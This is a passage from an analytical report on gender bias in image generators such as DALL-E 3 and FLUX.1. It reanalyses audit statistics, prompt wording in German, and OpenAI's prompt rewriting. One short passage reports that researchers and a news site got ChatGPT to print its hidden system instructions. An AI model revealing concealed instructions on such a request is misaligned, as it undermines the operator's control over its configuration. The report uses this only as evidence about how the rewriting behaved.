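The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, because estimating the real correlation would require the counts for each picture. For DALL-E 3's generic masculine pictures, a correlation of 0.2 means the expected female share varies between pictures with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points around the average of 28%. A collection that mixes biologists with mechanical engineers could easily vary that much or more, so 0.2 is not an extreme choice.

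The DALL-E 3 chi-square of 7.82 stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.13. If prompt rewriting pushed the true correlation below that, the paper's result would stand. The choice of ρ hardly matters for FLUX.1, because its chi-square of 33.74 would only fall to about 9.4 even at the maximum of ρ = 1. Pictures of very unequal size would increase the correction somewhat, but FLUX.1's result would remain significant.

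Both versions of the test also ignore the audit's matched design. The same 50 occupations appear under every wording, so the natural analysis would compare each occupation with itself across wordings. Some occupations may produce mostly men under any wording, and a matched test would remove such differences between occupations from the comparison. The DALL-E 3 result could therefore be stronger than the corrected figure suggests.

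A simple version would count the occupations in which the female share rose from the generic masculine to the pair form. If none were tied, a rise in at least 33 of the 50 would be significant at the 5% level. This count requires the labels for each picture. Without them, it is best to treat DALL-E 3's nine-point rise as suggestive and FLUX.1's thirty-point rise as solid.

Böckling and colleagues don't test the difference between STEM and social jobs, even though they included the social jobs as a control. The same correction gives each of the six gaps a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. Five of the gaps are larger than that, but DALL-E 3's gap of 8.5 points under the pair form could easily be chance. In English, FLUX.1's gap is 38 points and DALL-E 3's is 29, but the margins are too wide to say that FLUX.1 stereotypes more.

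Because the researchers selected traditionally male-dominated and female-dominated fields, a comparison of STEM with all other work would probably show smaller gaps.

The missing tests also affect the paper's explanation of FLUX.1's social pictures. The authors suggest that the masculine noun makes men more likely to appear and the occupation makes women more likely, so the two effects roughly cancel out. They say the lack of a significant difference between English and the pair form weakens this explanation. But the English prompts have no masculine noun, so the explanation predicts that they will give results similar to the pair form, and that both will show more women than the generic masculine. The pictures matched this prediction, with 64% women for English, 69% for the pair form and 40% for the generic masculine.

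The paper does not include the comparison that would test the idea most directly, English against the generic masculine. The published counts give a chi-square of 9.9, or about 6.0 after the correction for clustering, which is significant. For FLUX.1's STEM jobs, the same comparison gives only 3.3 before correction. English also produced more women there, 26% against 17%, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. DALL-E 3's STEM jobs show no sign of a difference, with the two shares less than half a percentage point apart.

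### One figure, three baselines

Women are 28.3% of the people in DALL-E 3's STEM pictures under the generic masculine. Whether that is too few depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Women | DALL-E 3's 28.3% in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 21.7 points lower |
| American STEM workforce, as the paper cites it | 34% | 5.7 points lower |
| German STEM workforce, as the paper cites it | 16.2% | 12.1 points higher |

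Allowing for clustering with the same assumed correlation, the 95% margin around 28.3% is about 7 points either way. An even split and the German figure lie well outside that range, but the American 34% lies just inside it. The audit is therefore good evidence that DALL-E 3 falls short of an even split and exceeds the German share, but only weak evidence that it amplifies the American imbalance.

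The paper applies its baselines inconsistently. It says that FLUX.1's 17.2% share of women under the generic masculine fails to match even the real world, where women hold about a third of STEM jobs, but that third is the American figure. The prompt was in German, and FLUX.1's result is only one point above the German figure of 16.2%, which the paper also gives.

Newer figures are close to both workforce baselines. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) reports that men made up 65% of the US STEM workforce in 2023, which leaves 35% for women. In Germany, where STEM is abbreviated as MINT, *MINT-Frühjahrsreport 2026* (Anger, Betz and colleagues, 2026) reports that women held 16.5% of STEM jobs in the third quarter of 2025, up from 13.8% at the end of 2012.

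The German number also shows that the audit's 16.2% fits STEM as a whole, not only engineers. The audit's source, VDI's *Ingenieurmonitor 2023/IV* (2024), mainly tracks vacancies and unemployment in engineering and computing, but Anger and colleagues found nearly the same share for all STEM workers.

The two countries' statistics don't cover the same jobs, however. The American STEM workforce includes three quite different groups, according to the National Science Board:

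- Science and engineering jobs, such as software developer, where women are 27%.
- Related jobs, such as nurse and physician, where women are 65%.
- "Middle-skill" jobs, such as carpenter and electrician, where women are 11%.

The audit's 34% is an average across this mixture. Geologists belong with the scientists and engineers, and if most of the other 49 occupations do too, 27% is the fairer American baseline. DALL-E 3's 28.3% would then nearly match the workforce, and the amplification in the table would result from counting nurses as STEM.

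A separate problem is that the German figure covers large skilled trades, such as metalworking and electrical work, as well as graduate professions. Among the graduate professions, Anger and colleagues found that women held 48.3% of jobs in biology and chemistry but only 12.2% in electrical engineering.

A workforce average also gives the most weight to the occupations with the most workers, while the audit gave each occupation one picture, so the matching baseline would be the unweighted average of the female shares in the 50 occupations. If half of them had female shares like those of biology and chemistry and the other half like that of electrical engineering, the German baseline would be about 30%, and DALL-E 3 would draw slightly too few women instead of far too many. If only ten resembled biology and chemistry, the baseline would be about 19%.

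Readers can't work out the actual gender split in these occupations because the paper doesn't list them. Its sample prompts name only one of the 50 STEM jobs, geologists, and one of the 20 social jobs, care assistants. The paper concludes that DALL-E 3 overrepresents men in the social jobs compared with real-world statistics. This is probably true of German care and teaching jobs, but without a workforce percentage the paper can't show how large the overrepresentation is.

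### Errors in the paper and missing data

The reported sample sizes for the two DALL-E 3 tests on STEM jobs are 916 and 904, but the paper's own totals add up to 919 and 899. Because one reported size is too small and the other too large, at least two of the three wordings' counts must have been different when the tests were run. The recomputed chi-squares are somewhat higher than the reported ones, but they too fall below the threshold after the correction for clustering (to about 3.1 and 3.3). The other six tests reproduce exactly.

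Several statements in the text also conflict with the numbers:

- The paper says that all three wordings gave more women than men in FLUX.1's social jobs. The generic masculine gave 52 men and 35 women, so 59.8% were men.
- The abstract reports a significant male bias under every wording. FLUX.1's STEM pictures under the pair form show 111 men and 99 women, a difference that a fair coin would often produce.
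- The discussion says that men still made up nearly two-thirds of the people in STEM pictures with the pair form. This is true of DALL-E 3 (62.9%) but not of FLUX.1 (52.9%).
- The abstract mentions 20 pictures of social occupations, but the methods section describes 60 prompts for each generator.
- In a passage on ethnicity, the paper refers to 1,612 STEM-related people drawn by DALL-E 3. The STEM counts add up to 1,352, and all of DALL-E 3's pictures together contain 1,624.

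None of these mistakes changes the main pattern, but the abstract makes the result seem simpler and more uniformly male than the counts support.

The authors also attribute FLUX.1's different behaviour partly to its supposed training on German grammar, but offer no evidence for this. They don't say which version of FLUX.1 they used, so someone who downloads [dev] today to repeat the audit may be testing a different generator. They report no generation settings or starting noise values, so even the right version would not produce the same images.

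The audit is a short workshop paper, which may explain much of this. It appears in the proceedings, edited by Britta Schulte and Nils Feldhus, of the *ISCA/ITG Workshop on Diversity in Large Speech and Language Models*, held in Berlin on 20 February 2025. The preprint record for Böckling and colleagues lists one version, dated 25 February 2025, with no link to data or code. No corrected or extended version seems to have followed.

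The missing labels matter because DALL-E 3 has been withdrawn, so the authors' files may be the only way to estimate the correlation within pictures or run the matched test. Klassert and colleagues, by contrast, released their code and pictures. Their collection includes group prompts in the German generic masculine and in English for 151 occupations, with four pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 [dev]. It has no group prompts in the pair form, so it can't show whether that wording changed DALL-E 3's pictures. But it could be used to measure how strongly gender clusters within DALL-E 3's groups and replace the assumed correlation of 0.2 with an estimate.

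## How the wording of a prompt changes the count

In the Magdeburg audit, FLUX.1 drew 17% women in STEM jobs when the prompt used the generic masculine and 47% when it used the pair form, although both wordings can refer to the same people. German readers also think of women more often when a job title mentions them.

### How people read the same wordings

Brohmer and colleagues (2024), who repeated a 2001 experiment in several laboratories, write that people are less likely to think of women when they read or hear the generic masculine. Explaining the convention doesn't seem to help much. In the experiments in *Gender Representations Elicited by the Gender Star Form*, participants were told beforehand that the generic masculine was meant for everyone, but after reading it they still accepted a continuation about men more often, and faster, than one about women.

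*Effects of Gender-Fair Language on the Cognitive Representation of Women* (Lenhart and Heckel, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people consistently read the generic masculine as male for jobs they associate with men, but usually did not for jobs they associate with women. FLUX.1 did not follow this pattern in the Magdeburg tests. It drew fewer women for prompts in the generic masculine than for English prompts, even for social jobs.

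The wording can also change what children think of a job. In *Yes I Can!*, Vervecken and Hannover ran two experiments with about 590 German- or Dutch-speaking primary school pupils in Germany and Belgium. A teacher read out job titles with short descriptions, using the pair form in some classes and the generic masculine in others. The children then rated each job on scales from 1 to 5. Eight of the jobs, such as inventor, were stereotypically male.

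In the first experiment, with 435 children, boys who heard the pair form gave slightly lower estimates of earnings in the male-typed jobs (3.71 against 3.85). Girls showed no significant difference. The second experiment, with 154 children, also asked how difficult and important each job was, and how confident the children were that they could pass the qualifying test.

| Ratings of male-typed jobs | Girls: generic masculine | Girls: pair form | Boys: generic masculine | Boys: pair form |
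|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 4.11 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Status (earnings and importance) | 4.04 | 3.78 | 4.09 | 3.91 |
| Confidence of passing the test | 2.26 | 2.52 | 2.99 | 3.23 |

When Vervecken and Hannover controlled for perceived difficulty, the wording no longer had a significant effect on confidence. The children apparently felt more confident because the jobs seemed easier. Mentioning women also made the jobs seem less prestigious. Since boys and girls gained about equally, girls remained roughly 0.7 points less confident than boys.

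Vervecken and Hannover assigned whole classes to a wording, so part of the difference could have come from a few classes that already held less stereotyped views. Lenhart and Heckel avoided this problem by randomising children within classes. Among their 218 third and fourth graders, the pair form raised girls' confidence about male-typed jobs but had no significant effect on boys.

One of their tasks is much like an image audit. The children imagined they were film producers and chose a first name for each character, knowing only the character's job. For nine male-typed jobs, such as astronaut and car mechanic, 17% of the names were female when the job title was in the generic masculine and 29% when it was in the pair form. Girls accounted for most of the change. Female names rose from 21% to 42% of the girls' choices and from 12% to 16% of the boys', and the boys' increase could be chance.

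Each character needed one name, so a child who wanted to include a woman had to leave out a man, whereas FLUX.1's images could show both side by side, and most did. The naming task is therefore a better test of whether the pair form changes who comes to mind first.

### Avoiding the masculine noun

If masculine job titles make people think of men and image generators depict them, a user could try leaving those titles out. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* tested this with MAGBIG, a set of 3,630 prompts covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. The researchers made 100 pictures per prompt with each of five multilingual generators (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina2), over 1.8 million pictures in all. They left out DALL-E 3, partly because running the full set on it and on Google's Imagen 3 would have cost more than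 $30,000.

For occupations, MAGBIG has four kinds of prompt. These are the German versions for an accountant, each of which follows the words for "a photo of the face of":

| Prompt type | German wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "eines Buchhalters" | An accountant, in the generic masculine |
| Indirect | "einer Person, die Finanzen für andere als Beruf verwaltet" | A person who manages finances for others as a profession |
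| Feminine | "einer Buchhalterin" | A female accountant |
| Gender star | "eine\*r Buchhalter\*in" | An accountant of any gender |

Native speakers corrected machine-translated drafts of the prompts. The researchers also checked that every direct prompt used a masculine noun, because translation software tends to produce a feminine one for jobs such as "maid".

Direct prompts gave strongly skewed results in every language tested, including Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender, so masculine nouns can't be the only cause. The amount of skew also didn't follow the language's grammar in any simple way. MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages use the generic masculine. Wording can still change the gender shown in an individual picture. With the same starting noise, MultiFusion's pictures for the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor"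 were almost identical except for the person's apparent gender.

Indirect prompts lowered the mean absolute deviation (MAD) on average, most of all in French and in AltDiffusion, but it stayed well above what a random choice of gender would give. This is about what one would expect, because "a person who manages finances for others" avoids a gendered job title but still describes an accountant, and the generator has presumably learned who tends to appear in pictures of that work.

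The MAGBIG study used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to compare pictures from indirect prompts with the original job-title prompt. These pictures usually fit the job title a little less well than pictures made from the title itself. Many still showed the right occupation, but as a person at work in a busy scene instead of a close-up of a face. That may be preferable for a careers brochure, but it would be a nuisance for a set of staff portraits. The generators also needed more attempts to produce 100 pictures with a visible face. The median rose from 109 to 122 for MultiFusion and from 105 to 118 for MuLan, with smaller rises for the other three.

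A low MAD can also mean that the generator failed to interpret the prompt. In MAGBIG's tests of languages that a model had not been trained on, such as Arabic for MultiFusion, MAD fell close to the random level, but the pictures also matched the prompts less well. Some prompts took thousands of attempts to yield 100 faces. If a generator can't process the word for "engineer", its pictures can't reflect a stereotype about engineers. Comparisons of bias between languages therefore need a check that the pictures show the right job.

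### Why the gender star leans towards women

The gender star is shorter than an indirect description and keeps the job title. In MAGBIG's German tests, it gave a slightly lower MAD than either direct or indirect prompts, and its images matched the job-title prompt slightly better than those from indirect descriptions. In the researchers' examples, adding the star could change the person pictured from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse.

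They trace this to the way a text encoder reads words. The encoder first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments, each with its own number:

- "Juristin", a female legal professional, becomes [5, 71], with 5 for the stem "Jurist" and 71 for the feminine ending "in".
- "Jurist\*in" becomes [5, 142, 71], with 142 for the star.

The star form contains every token of the feminine word, plus a symbol that rarely appears mid-word in German training text. If the encoder has learned little about that symbol, the feminine ending dominates.

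This explanation is plausible but can't be complete. MAGBIG's feminine prompts produced almost only women. If the star had no effect, the star prompts would have done the same, and their MAD would have been close to the maximum of 0.5. Instead, it was slightly below that of the direct prompts, so the star, or the separation it creates, must affect the output.

MAGBIG's spelling of the asterisk form adds to the lean toward women. Without its asterisks, "eine\*r Buchhalter\*in" is "einer Buchhalterin", the feminine prompt. The researchers could have written the article as "eines\*r", which includes the masculine "eines", but chose the shorter spelling. For doctors they used "Ärzt\*in", which takes its stem from the feminine "Ärztin", not the masculine "Arzt". Other spellings might produce more images of men.

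In the experiments on the gender star form, it also led human readers to favour women, though somewhat less strongly than the generic masculine led them to favour men. The pair form gave the most balanced result. In the Magdeburg pictures, FLUX.1 also came close to an even split with the pair form for STEM jobs, but 69% of the people it showed in social jobs were women.

### Words whose grammar contradicts the stereotype

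In most German job titles, grammar is hard to separate from meaning. "Geologe", for example, is grammatically masculine and also means a male geologist. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 200 nouns in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype. "Die Wache" (the guard), for instance, is grammatically feminine even when the guard is a man, but the stereotypical guard is male. The researchers compared each noun with its English and Chinese translations. DALL-E 3, FLUX1.1 [pro] and Ideogram v3 produced a total of 28,800 pictures. Three vision-language models labelled them, and a label counted when at least two agreed.

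Across the five languages, prompts with masculine nouns produced 73% men, compared with 22% for their English translations. The English figure is so low because the researchers chose masculine nouns with female stereotypes. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect. According to the abstract, they produced 38% women, compared with 28% in English, but the English figures in the detailed results average about 35%, and the difference reported in the text is only 3 points.

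The German results vary a lot between generators. The table gives the female share.

| Generator | Masculine nouns: English | Masculine nouns: German | Feminine nouns: English | Feminine nouns: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 79% | 14% | 19% | 44% |
| Ideogram v3 | 89% | 18% | 35% | 49% |
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 23% | 53% | 25% |

FLUX1.1 [pro] drew more men when the German noun was masculine and more women when it was feminine. DALL-E 3 drew about a quarter women in German with either form, so the switch to German affected its results but the gender of the noun did not. If OpenAI's prompt rewriting translated the German into English before the image was made, much of the grammatical gender would have been lost. That would explain why the two German shares are nearly equal, but not why both are so far below the English ones.

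The 51-point effect of masculine nouns is probably too high as an estimate for job titles. Many of the nouns aren't occupations. The German list includes "Courage", "Weisheit" (wisdom) and "Luftwaffe" (air force). It also has "Tratsch" (gossip) twice and treats "Luder", a neuter noun, as masculine. Some translations name women, such as "teenage girl" for "Backfisch", an old-fashioned masculine noun. If the English prompts used these translations, some of them asked for a woman explicitly while the German ones did not, and this alone would create a large gap.

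Saeed and colleagues report that the effect persists among occupations, but by their breakdown only about 15 of the 66 occupational nouns are masculine, or three per language.

The German prompts also contained gendered words other than the nouns. German articles and pronouns have to agree with the noun, so in one of the prompts a feminine noun required "ihre Aufgabe" (her task) and a masculine noun required "seine Aufgabe" (his task), where English had "their task". The comparison is realistic because a real user would have to write it this way too, but it measures the effect of a whole gendered sentence, which may be stronger than that of a single job title such as "Geologen".

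### Do German prompts produce more women than English ones?

Klassert and colleagues ran MAGBIG's German and English prompts on DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 [dev], along with Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5. They added prompts for groups and made four pictures per prompt, producing 21,140 pictures for 151 occupations. Across all occupations, DALL-E 3 drew about as many women as men, and FLUX.1 [dev] drew more women. The other three drew more than 55% men in both languages.

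Klassert and colleagues' breakdown by type of job combines all five generators. They read it as showing less bias in German in most categories, since women's share rose in technical jobs and fell in health care. But the German prompts included feminine job titles, which specify a woman, and the English prompts did not. They say they excluded the feminine prompts when they calculated MAD, but they don't mention excluding them from the female shares, and they describe one chart of overall shares as using all prompt groups.

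The paper lists five types of German prompt but counts 604 German prompts, which is four sets of 151, so one type must be missing from the count. The missing type is most likely the gender star, because the paper reports no results for it but does discuss the feminine prompts. That would leave the direct, indirect, feminine and group prompts.

Feminine titles would then be a quarter of the German prompts. The last column below estimates the female share without them, assuming that they supplied a quarter of the faces and that all of those faces were women's:

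share without feminine prompts = (published share − 0.25) / 0.75

| Type of job | English | German, as published | German, estimate without feminine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and maintenance | 14.0% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Technical and engineering | 25.9% | 34.2% | 12.3% |
| Business and management | 37.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% |
| Service and hospitality | 49.0% | 44.7% | 26.2% |
| Administrative and office | 56.4% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
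| Healthcare and social services | 72.1% | 58.7% | 44.9% |

On this estimate, German prompts produced fewer women than English ones in every type of job, including engineering. The true correction could be smaller, because group pictures contain several faces and the feminine portraits may have supplied well under a quarter of the total. But even if they supplied only about 11% of the faces, that would explain the whole rise in technical jobs. The published figures are therefore no evidence that German wording produces more women in images of engineers.

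The fall in the share of women in health care, from 72.1% in English to 58.7% in German, is a much more reliable finding. Feminine prompts can only raise the German figure, so if the total includes them, the real fall was even larger. The share of women in service and office jobs was also lower in German. With the direct prompts, Playground v2.5 also drew more men in German (over 80%) than in English (about 70%).

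All of this fits the explanation that the generic masculine raises the share of men in pictures of every kind of job, as it did in FLUX.1's Magdeburg pictures. Anyone with the released pictures could settle this by recalculating the gender shares for each prompt type.

Klassert and colleagues also compared their German results with the Federal Employment Agency's employment figures for February 2024. In technical jobs, every generator except Playground v2.5 produced a smaller share of men than the actual workforce has, and the researchers found no general amplification. However, they used only German prompts for this comparison, so some of the women who made the generators look fairer than the labour market may have appeared because the prompt specified women.

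Their MAD scores exclude the feminine prompts and are split into "direct" prompts and a "neutral" group, which combines indirect descriptions with prompts for groups of people. The neutral group scored lower for every generator in both languages, but some of this apparent benefit may come from counting more people. Four group pictures show many more faces than four portraits do, and small samples inflate MAD. MAGBIG is better evidence that indirect descriptions reduce bias because it had 100 pictures for every prompt.

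### What human voters thought of the pictures

Klassert and colleagues also let website visitors compare two generators' images for the same prompt. Visitors made 459 comparisons over one month, voting on bias, image quality and fit to the prompt. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one side should win.

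On bias, DALL-E 3 ranked first with 1082 points and FLUX.1 [dev] ranked fourth of five with 959. With a gap that size, voters would be expected to prefer DALL-E 3 to FLUX.1 [dev] about two times out of three. In the English comparisons alone, Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3 practically tied (1030 to 1024). On image quality, FLUX.1 [dev] ranked first and DALL-E 3 last.

Voters judged gender and ethnicity together, against what they thought society expects, so the bias ratings don't measure gender bias alone. The generators differed far more on ethnicity than on gender. For English prompts, the classifier labelled 87% of the faces from FLUX.1 [dev] as white, compared with 43% for DALL-E 3. That could easily explain why voters rated FLUX.1 [dev] poorly even though it drew plenty of women. The researchers collected no personal information about the voters, so it is unknown whether men and women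 judged the pictures differently.

Ratings of how well the images fit the prompt depended on the prompt's language. DALL-E 3 ranked first for German prompts and last for English ones. Klassert and colleagues attribute the German result to DALL-E 3's automatic rewriting of prompts into detailed English ones.

### Asking for diversity

Users can also ask for variety directly. Raza and colleagues added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" to the prompts for their five occupations, along with requests for a single person, no stereotypes and a realistic style. They aimed for ten pictures per cell with each version of the prompt. The table gives the female share for the two generators most relevant to this report.

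| Occupation | DALL-E 3: plain prompt | DALL-E 3: diversity prompt | FLUX.1 [dev]: plain prompt | FLUX.1 [dev]: diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60% | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| CEO | 70% | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Athlete | 90% | 71% | 40% | 22% |
| Teacher | 70% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Nurse | 30% | 29% | 100% | 100% |

The samples for software engineers are tiny, which weakens a result that looks impressive, particularly for FLUX.1 [dev]. Ten pictures can't give 43%, so the figure must be three women out of seven, and some pictures probably dropped out of the count. Assuming no pictures are missing from the other counts, Fisher's exact test, a significance test suited to small counts, gives a *p*-value of just over 5% for FLUX.1 [dev] and about 9% for DALL-E 3, so neither change is significant at the usual 5% level. Grok-2, another of the five generators, clearly did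 respond, going from no women to only women among its software engineers.

The diversity prompt also did not bring the jobs closer to an even split. Averaged over the five occupations, MAD rose from 0.22 to 0.30 for DALL-E 3 and barely changed for FLUX.1 [dev], from 0.31 to 0.30. DALL-E 3 already drew more women than men as software engineers, so adding women moved that job further from an even split, which Raza and colleagues call overcorrection.

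The instruction makes overcorrection likely. It specifies diversity "across the batch", but the code that Raza and colleagues published requests one picture at a time. The generator has no record of earlier pictures, so it can't alternate between men and women. It can only make each picture look more "diverse", and a generator that has learned to connect that word with women or particular ethnic groups will draw them repeatedly.

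### A changed default or an obeyed instruction

The share of women in generated images can rise for two reasons. The generator's default may have weakened, so that a prompt that leaves gender open produces a more even mix, or the prompt may have asked for women. MAGBIG's feminine prompts are the clearest example of the second. With these prompts, the generators drew women almost every time, even in jobs they otherwise showed as male. This shows that they could already draw female firefighters, and their default for a firefighter of unspecified gender did not change.

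To a German reader, the pair form "Geologen und Geologinnen" is a polite way of saying "geologists", but it explicitly mentions women, so in a prompt it is closer to an instruction to show them. In the Magdeburg audit, the pair form led FLUX.1 to add women to images of both STEM and social jobs, but the gap between the two barely changed. If the wording had weakened the model's stereotypes about jobs, that gap should have shrunk. DALL-E 3's gap did shrink, though possibly by chance.

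Indirect descriptions are a better test of a generator's default because they mention neither men nor women. In MAGBIG, they reduced the gender skew but did not eliminate it. The gender star falls between neutral and gendered wording, because writers intend it as neutral but it puts a feminine ending in the prompt.

Someone who needs a gender-balanced set of pictures of engineers can toss a coin before each one to decide whether to ask for a male or a female engineer. If the generator follows explicit requests as reliably as the generators tested in MAGBIG did, the set will be roughly even. This doesn't help the many people who just type "an engineer", unless the provider makes a similar choice for them before the prompt reaches the model.

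## Why audits of DALL-E 3 disagree

OpenAI built DALL-E 3 to rewrite prompts automatically, often adding a gender when the user had not specified one. This is probably the main reason audits of DALL-E 3 contradict one another.

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated images of 30 professions and got more women than men in 28 of them. Women were 76% of the scientists and 82% of the surgeons. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, generated images of 85 occupations and got 39 women and 272 men. They also requested images of professors and students in eleven fields, and 42 of the 43 people in each group were men.

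The two audits look much alike on paper:

| | Hammad and Sowah | Leppälampi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When they made the pictures | Late February 2024 or later | March and April 2024 |
| Access | OpenAI's API | ChatGPT-4, paid account |
| Prompt | "a Doctor" | "An image of a speech therapist" |
| People requested | One | One |
| Picture style requested | None | None |
| Pictures per occupation | 50 | 4 |
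| Pictures in total | About 1,500 | 311 usable, from 340 |
| Result | More women in 28 of 30 professions | 12.5% women |

### What can't explain the gap

Chance can't explain the disagreement. Finding one woman among 43 professors would be unlikely if the true share of women were above about 12%, and finding 76% women among 50 scientists would be unlikely if the true share were below 60%.

Hammad and Sowah overstate their precision, because their published *p*-values match a sample of 100 pictures per profession when they had only 50. For architects they report 0.368, the value for a 55 to 45 split of 100 pictures. They seem to have entered percentages as if they were counts. With *p*-values recalculated for 50 pictures, about 24 of DALL-E 3's 30 professions still differ significantly from an even split, compared with 27 in the paper. Only two professions lacked a female majority, so at least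 22 had significantly more women than men.

Labelling is also an unlikely cause, because both teams labelled pictures from other generators, and raters who tended to see women, or men, would have skewed those counts in the same direction. Hammad and Sowah labelled 98% of the surgeons from Stable Diffusion XL as men, as well as 100% from Stable Cascade and 82% from Meta's Emu. Leppälampi and colleagues counted 153 women and 138 men in pictures from Ideogram.

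Leppälampi and colleagues discarded 29 of DALL-E 3's pictures for reasons such as a helmet hiding the face. If all 29 had shown women, the female share would still have been only 20%.

The choice of occupations doesn't help either. Leppälampi and colleagues sorted theirs by the share of women in the Finnish workforce:

| Women in the Finnish workforce | Women drawn by DALL-E 3 | Women drawn by Ideogram |
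|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| 60–90% | 8.9% | 64.8% |
| 40–60% | 3.2% | 48.4% |
| 10–40% | 0% | 34.8% |
| Under 10% | 1.8% | 7.6% |

Hammad and Sowah found that 73% of the pilots DALL-E 3 drew were women, a larger share than the table shows for even the most female-dominated jobs. In the table, the share of women in DALL-E 3's pictures rises with their share of the workforce but never reaches half, so the pictures combine a gender stereotype with a strong male default. Almost everybody in Leppälampi and colleagues' DALL-E 3 pictures was a man, so their conclusion that image generators tend to show students as women and professors as men fits only their Ideogram pictures.

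The dates of the audits are a weak explanation on their own. Hammad and Sowah suspect that OpenAI had fixed an earlier bias against women, because researchers at Charles Sturt University in Australia had found only 29.7% women in DALL-E 3's pictures. (Hammad and Sowah say in one place that this figure is for pharmacists and in another that it is for medical professionals, and they cite a paper on medical students.) But they ran their own experiments during Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people, which began in February 2024, and Leppälampi and colleagues got almost only men in March and April. A general fix would have affected those results too, unless OpenAI made it later in the year and then reversed it.

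### How the rewriting worked

Rewriting put a language model between the user and the image generator:

1. The user typed a prompt, such as "a Doctor".
2. A language model, following instructions that OpenAI had written, turned it into a longer description.
3. DALL-E 3 drew that description and never saw the original prompt by itself.

Hammad and Sowah noticed the rewriting because the API returned the new prompt with the picture. In one case, "A Doctor" became a paragraph about a medical professional who was "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender", wearing a white coat and a stethoscope, with her hair in a bun. They then added a sentence saying the prompt was complete and asking for no changes. The language model rewrote it anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties with a gentle smile.

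The request for no change failed, at least in that wording. The language model processed it as more text, and the user had no setting that turned the rewriting off. The two results don't show that the extra sentence made the doctor a man, because each was a single output from a process that varied every time.

If DALL-E 3 always followed a gender named in the description, the share of women in its pictures would be:

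female share = *w* + *u* × *d*

Here *w* is the proportion of rewritten prompts that specify a woman, *u* is the proportion that leave gender open, and *d* is the share of those open prompts for which the image model draws a woman. If every rewritten prompt specifies a gender, *u* is zero and the image model's own associations don't affect the result. The audit then measures which genders the language model chose.

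If DALL-E 3 would have drawn 14% of surgeons as women when the prompt didn't specify gender, at least 79% of the rewritten surgeon prompts must have specified a woman to reach the 82% that Hammad and Sowah found. They quote only the two doctor prompts, but counting the gender words in all 1,500 rewritten prompts would test this explanation directly.

### What OpenAI wanted from it

OpenAI explained in its 2023 system card that ChatGPT rewrote prompts partly to add interesting details, because vague requests produced dull pictures. The rewriting also removed the names of public figures and replaced branded objects with generic descriptions.

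Diversity was a separate aim, which OpenAI had already pursued with DALL-E 2 in 2022. If a prompt didn't specify a person's characteristics, ChatGPT was supposed to add some, which OpenAI called "grounding" the prompt. OpenAI chose to show groups as more varied than the model would by default, and said the result might not match the population of any particular country.

The company scored different set-ups on how closely the rewritten prompts followed its ideal. The scores mean something only relative to one another:

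| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 60.8 |
| Tuned for diversity | None | 64.0 |
| Tuned for diversity | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned for diversity | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because a second step would have made the product slower and more complex. That version was only slightly better than doing nothing, so ChatGPT may well have often left gender open even at launch.

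OpenAI also warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce its own biases. Early versions sometimes added people that users hadn't requested. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles.

### ChatGPT and the API

The most plausible explanation for the contradiction is that the two teams reached DALL-E 3 through different rewriting systems. OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT and the API could differ, and several later observations suggest that they did:

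- In December 2023, Derek Leben used a prompt that made ChatGPT print its hidden instructions. According to Conitzer and Leben (2024), in *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright*, one rule required a descent and a gender for every person in a picture.
- In January 2024, Vincent Conitzer found that this rule had disappeared from ChatGPT's instructions, with a visible effect on its pictures of scientists and basketball players.
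- In the same month, developers using the API complained that their prompts were still gaining such details, in a forum thread called *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*
- In late February or later, Hammad and Sowah's API prompts still came back with a descent and a gender added.
- In March and April, Leppälampi and colleagues used ChatGPT, and 87.5% of the people they got were men.

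The Decoder, a technology news site, got the same text from different accounts when it asked the language model to print its instructions. That would be unlikely if the model were making them up.

OpenAI's own test, published in March 2025, provides further support. When DALL-E 3 drew individuals, 86% were men, very close to the figure from Leppälampi and colleagues. In that test, a chat model passed the requests on to DALL-E 3, as in ChatGPT.

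Through the API, Raza and colleagues' plain prompts gave 64% women on average. But the audits don't fully agree. Only three of Raza and colleagues' ten nurses (30%) were women, while the averages that Hammad and Sowah report for their four generators imply about 84% for DALL-E 3. Even with such a small sample, the difference is too large to put down to chance.

Sending the same prompts through ChatGPT and the API in the same week would have shown decisively whether the access route explains the disagreement, but nobody seems to have done this. Now that DALL-E 3 has been withdrawn, the evidence for this explanation will probably remain circumstantial. It is still much stronger than the evidence that any other difference between the two audits is responsible.

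Leppälampi and colleagues suggest that results also differ because OpenAI had cut the number of pictures ChatGPT made per request, so they had to ask several times to get four. A language model can easily make two of the four people women if it writes all four descriptions at once, but it can't balance them if it writes one at a time. This can't fully explain the difference, because a model that picked a gender at random each time would still draw about half women. Making fewer pictures per request could matter only if something else pushed each choice towards men.

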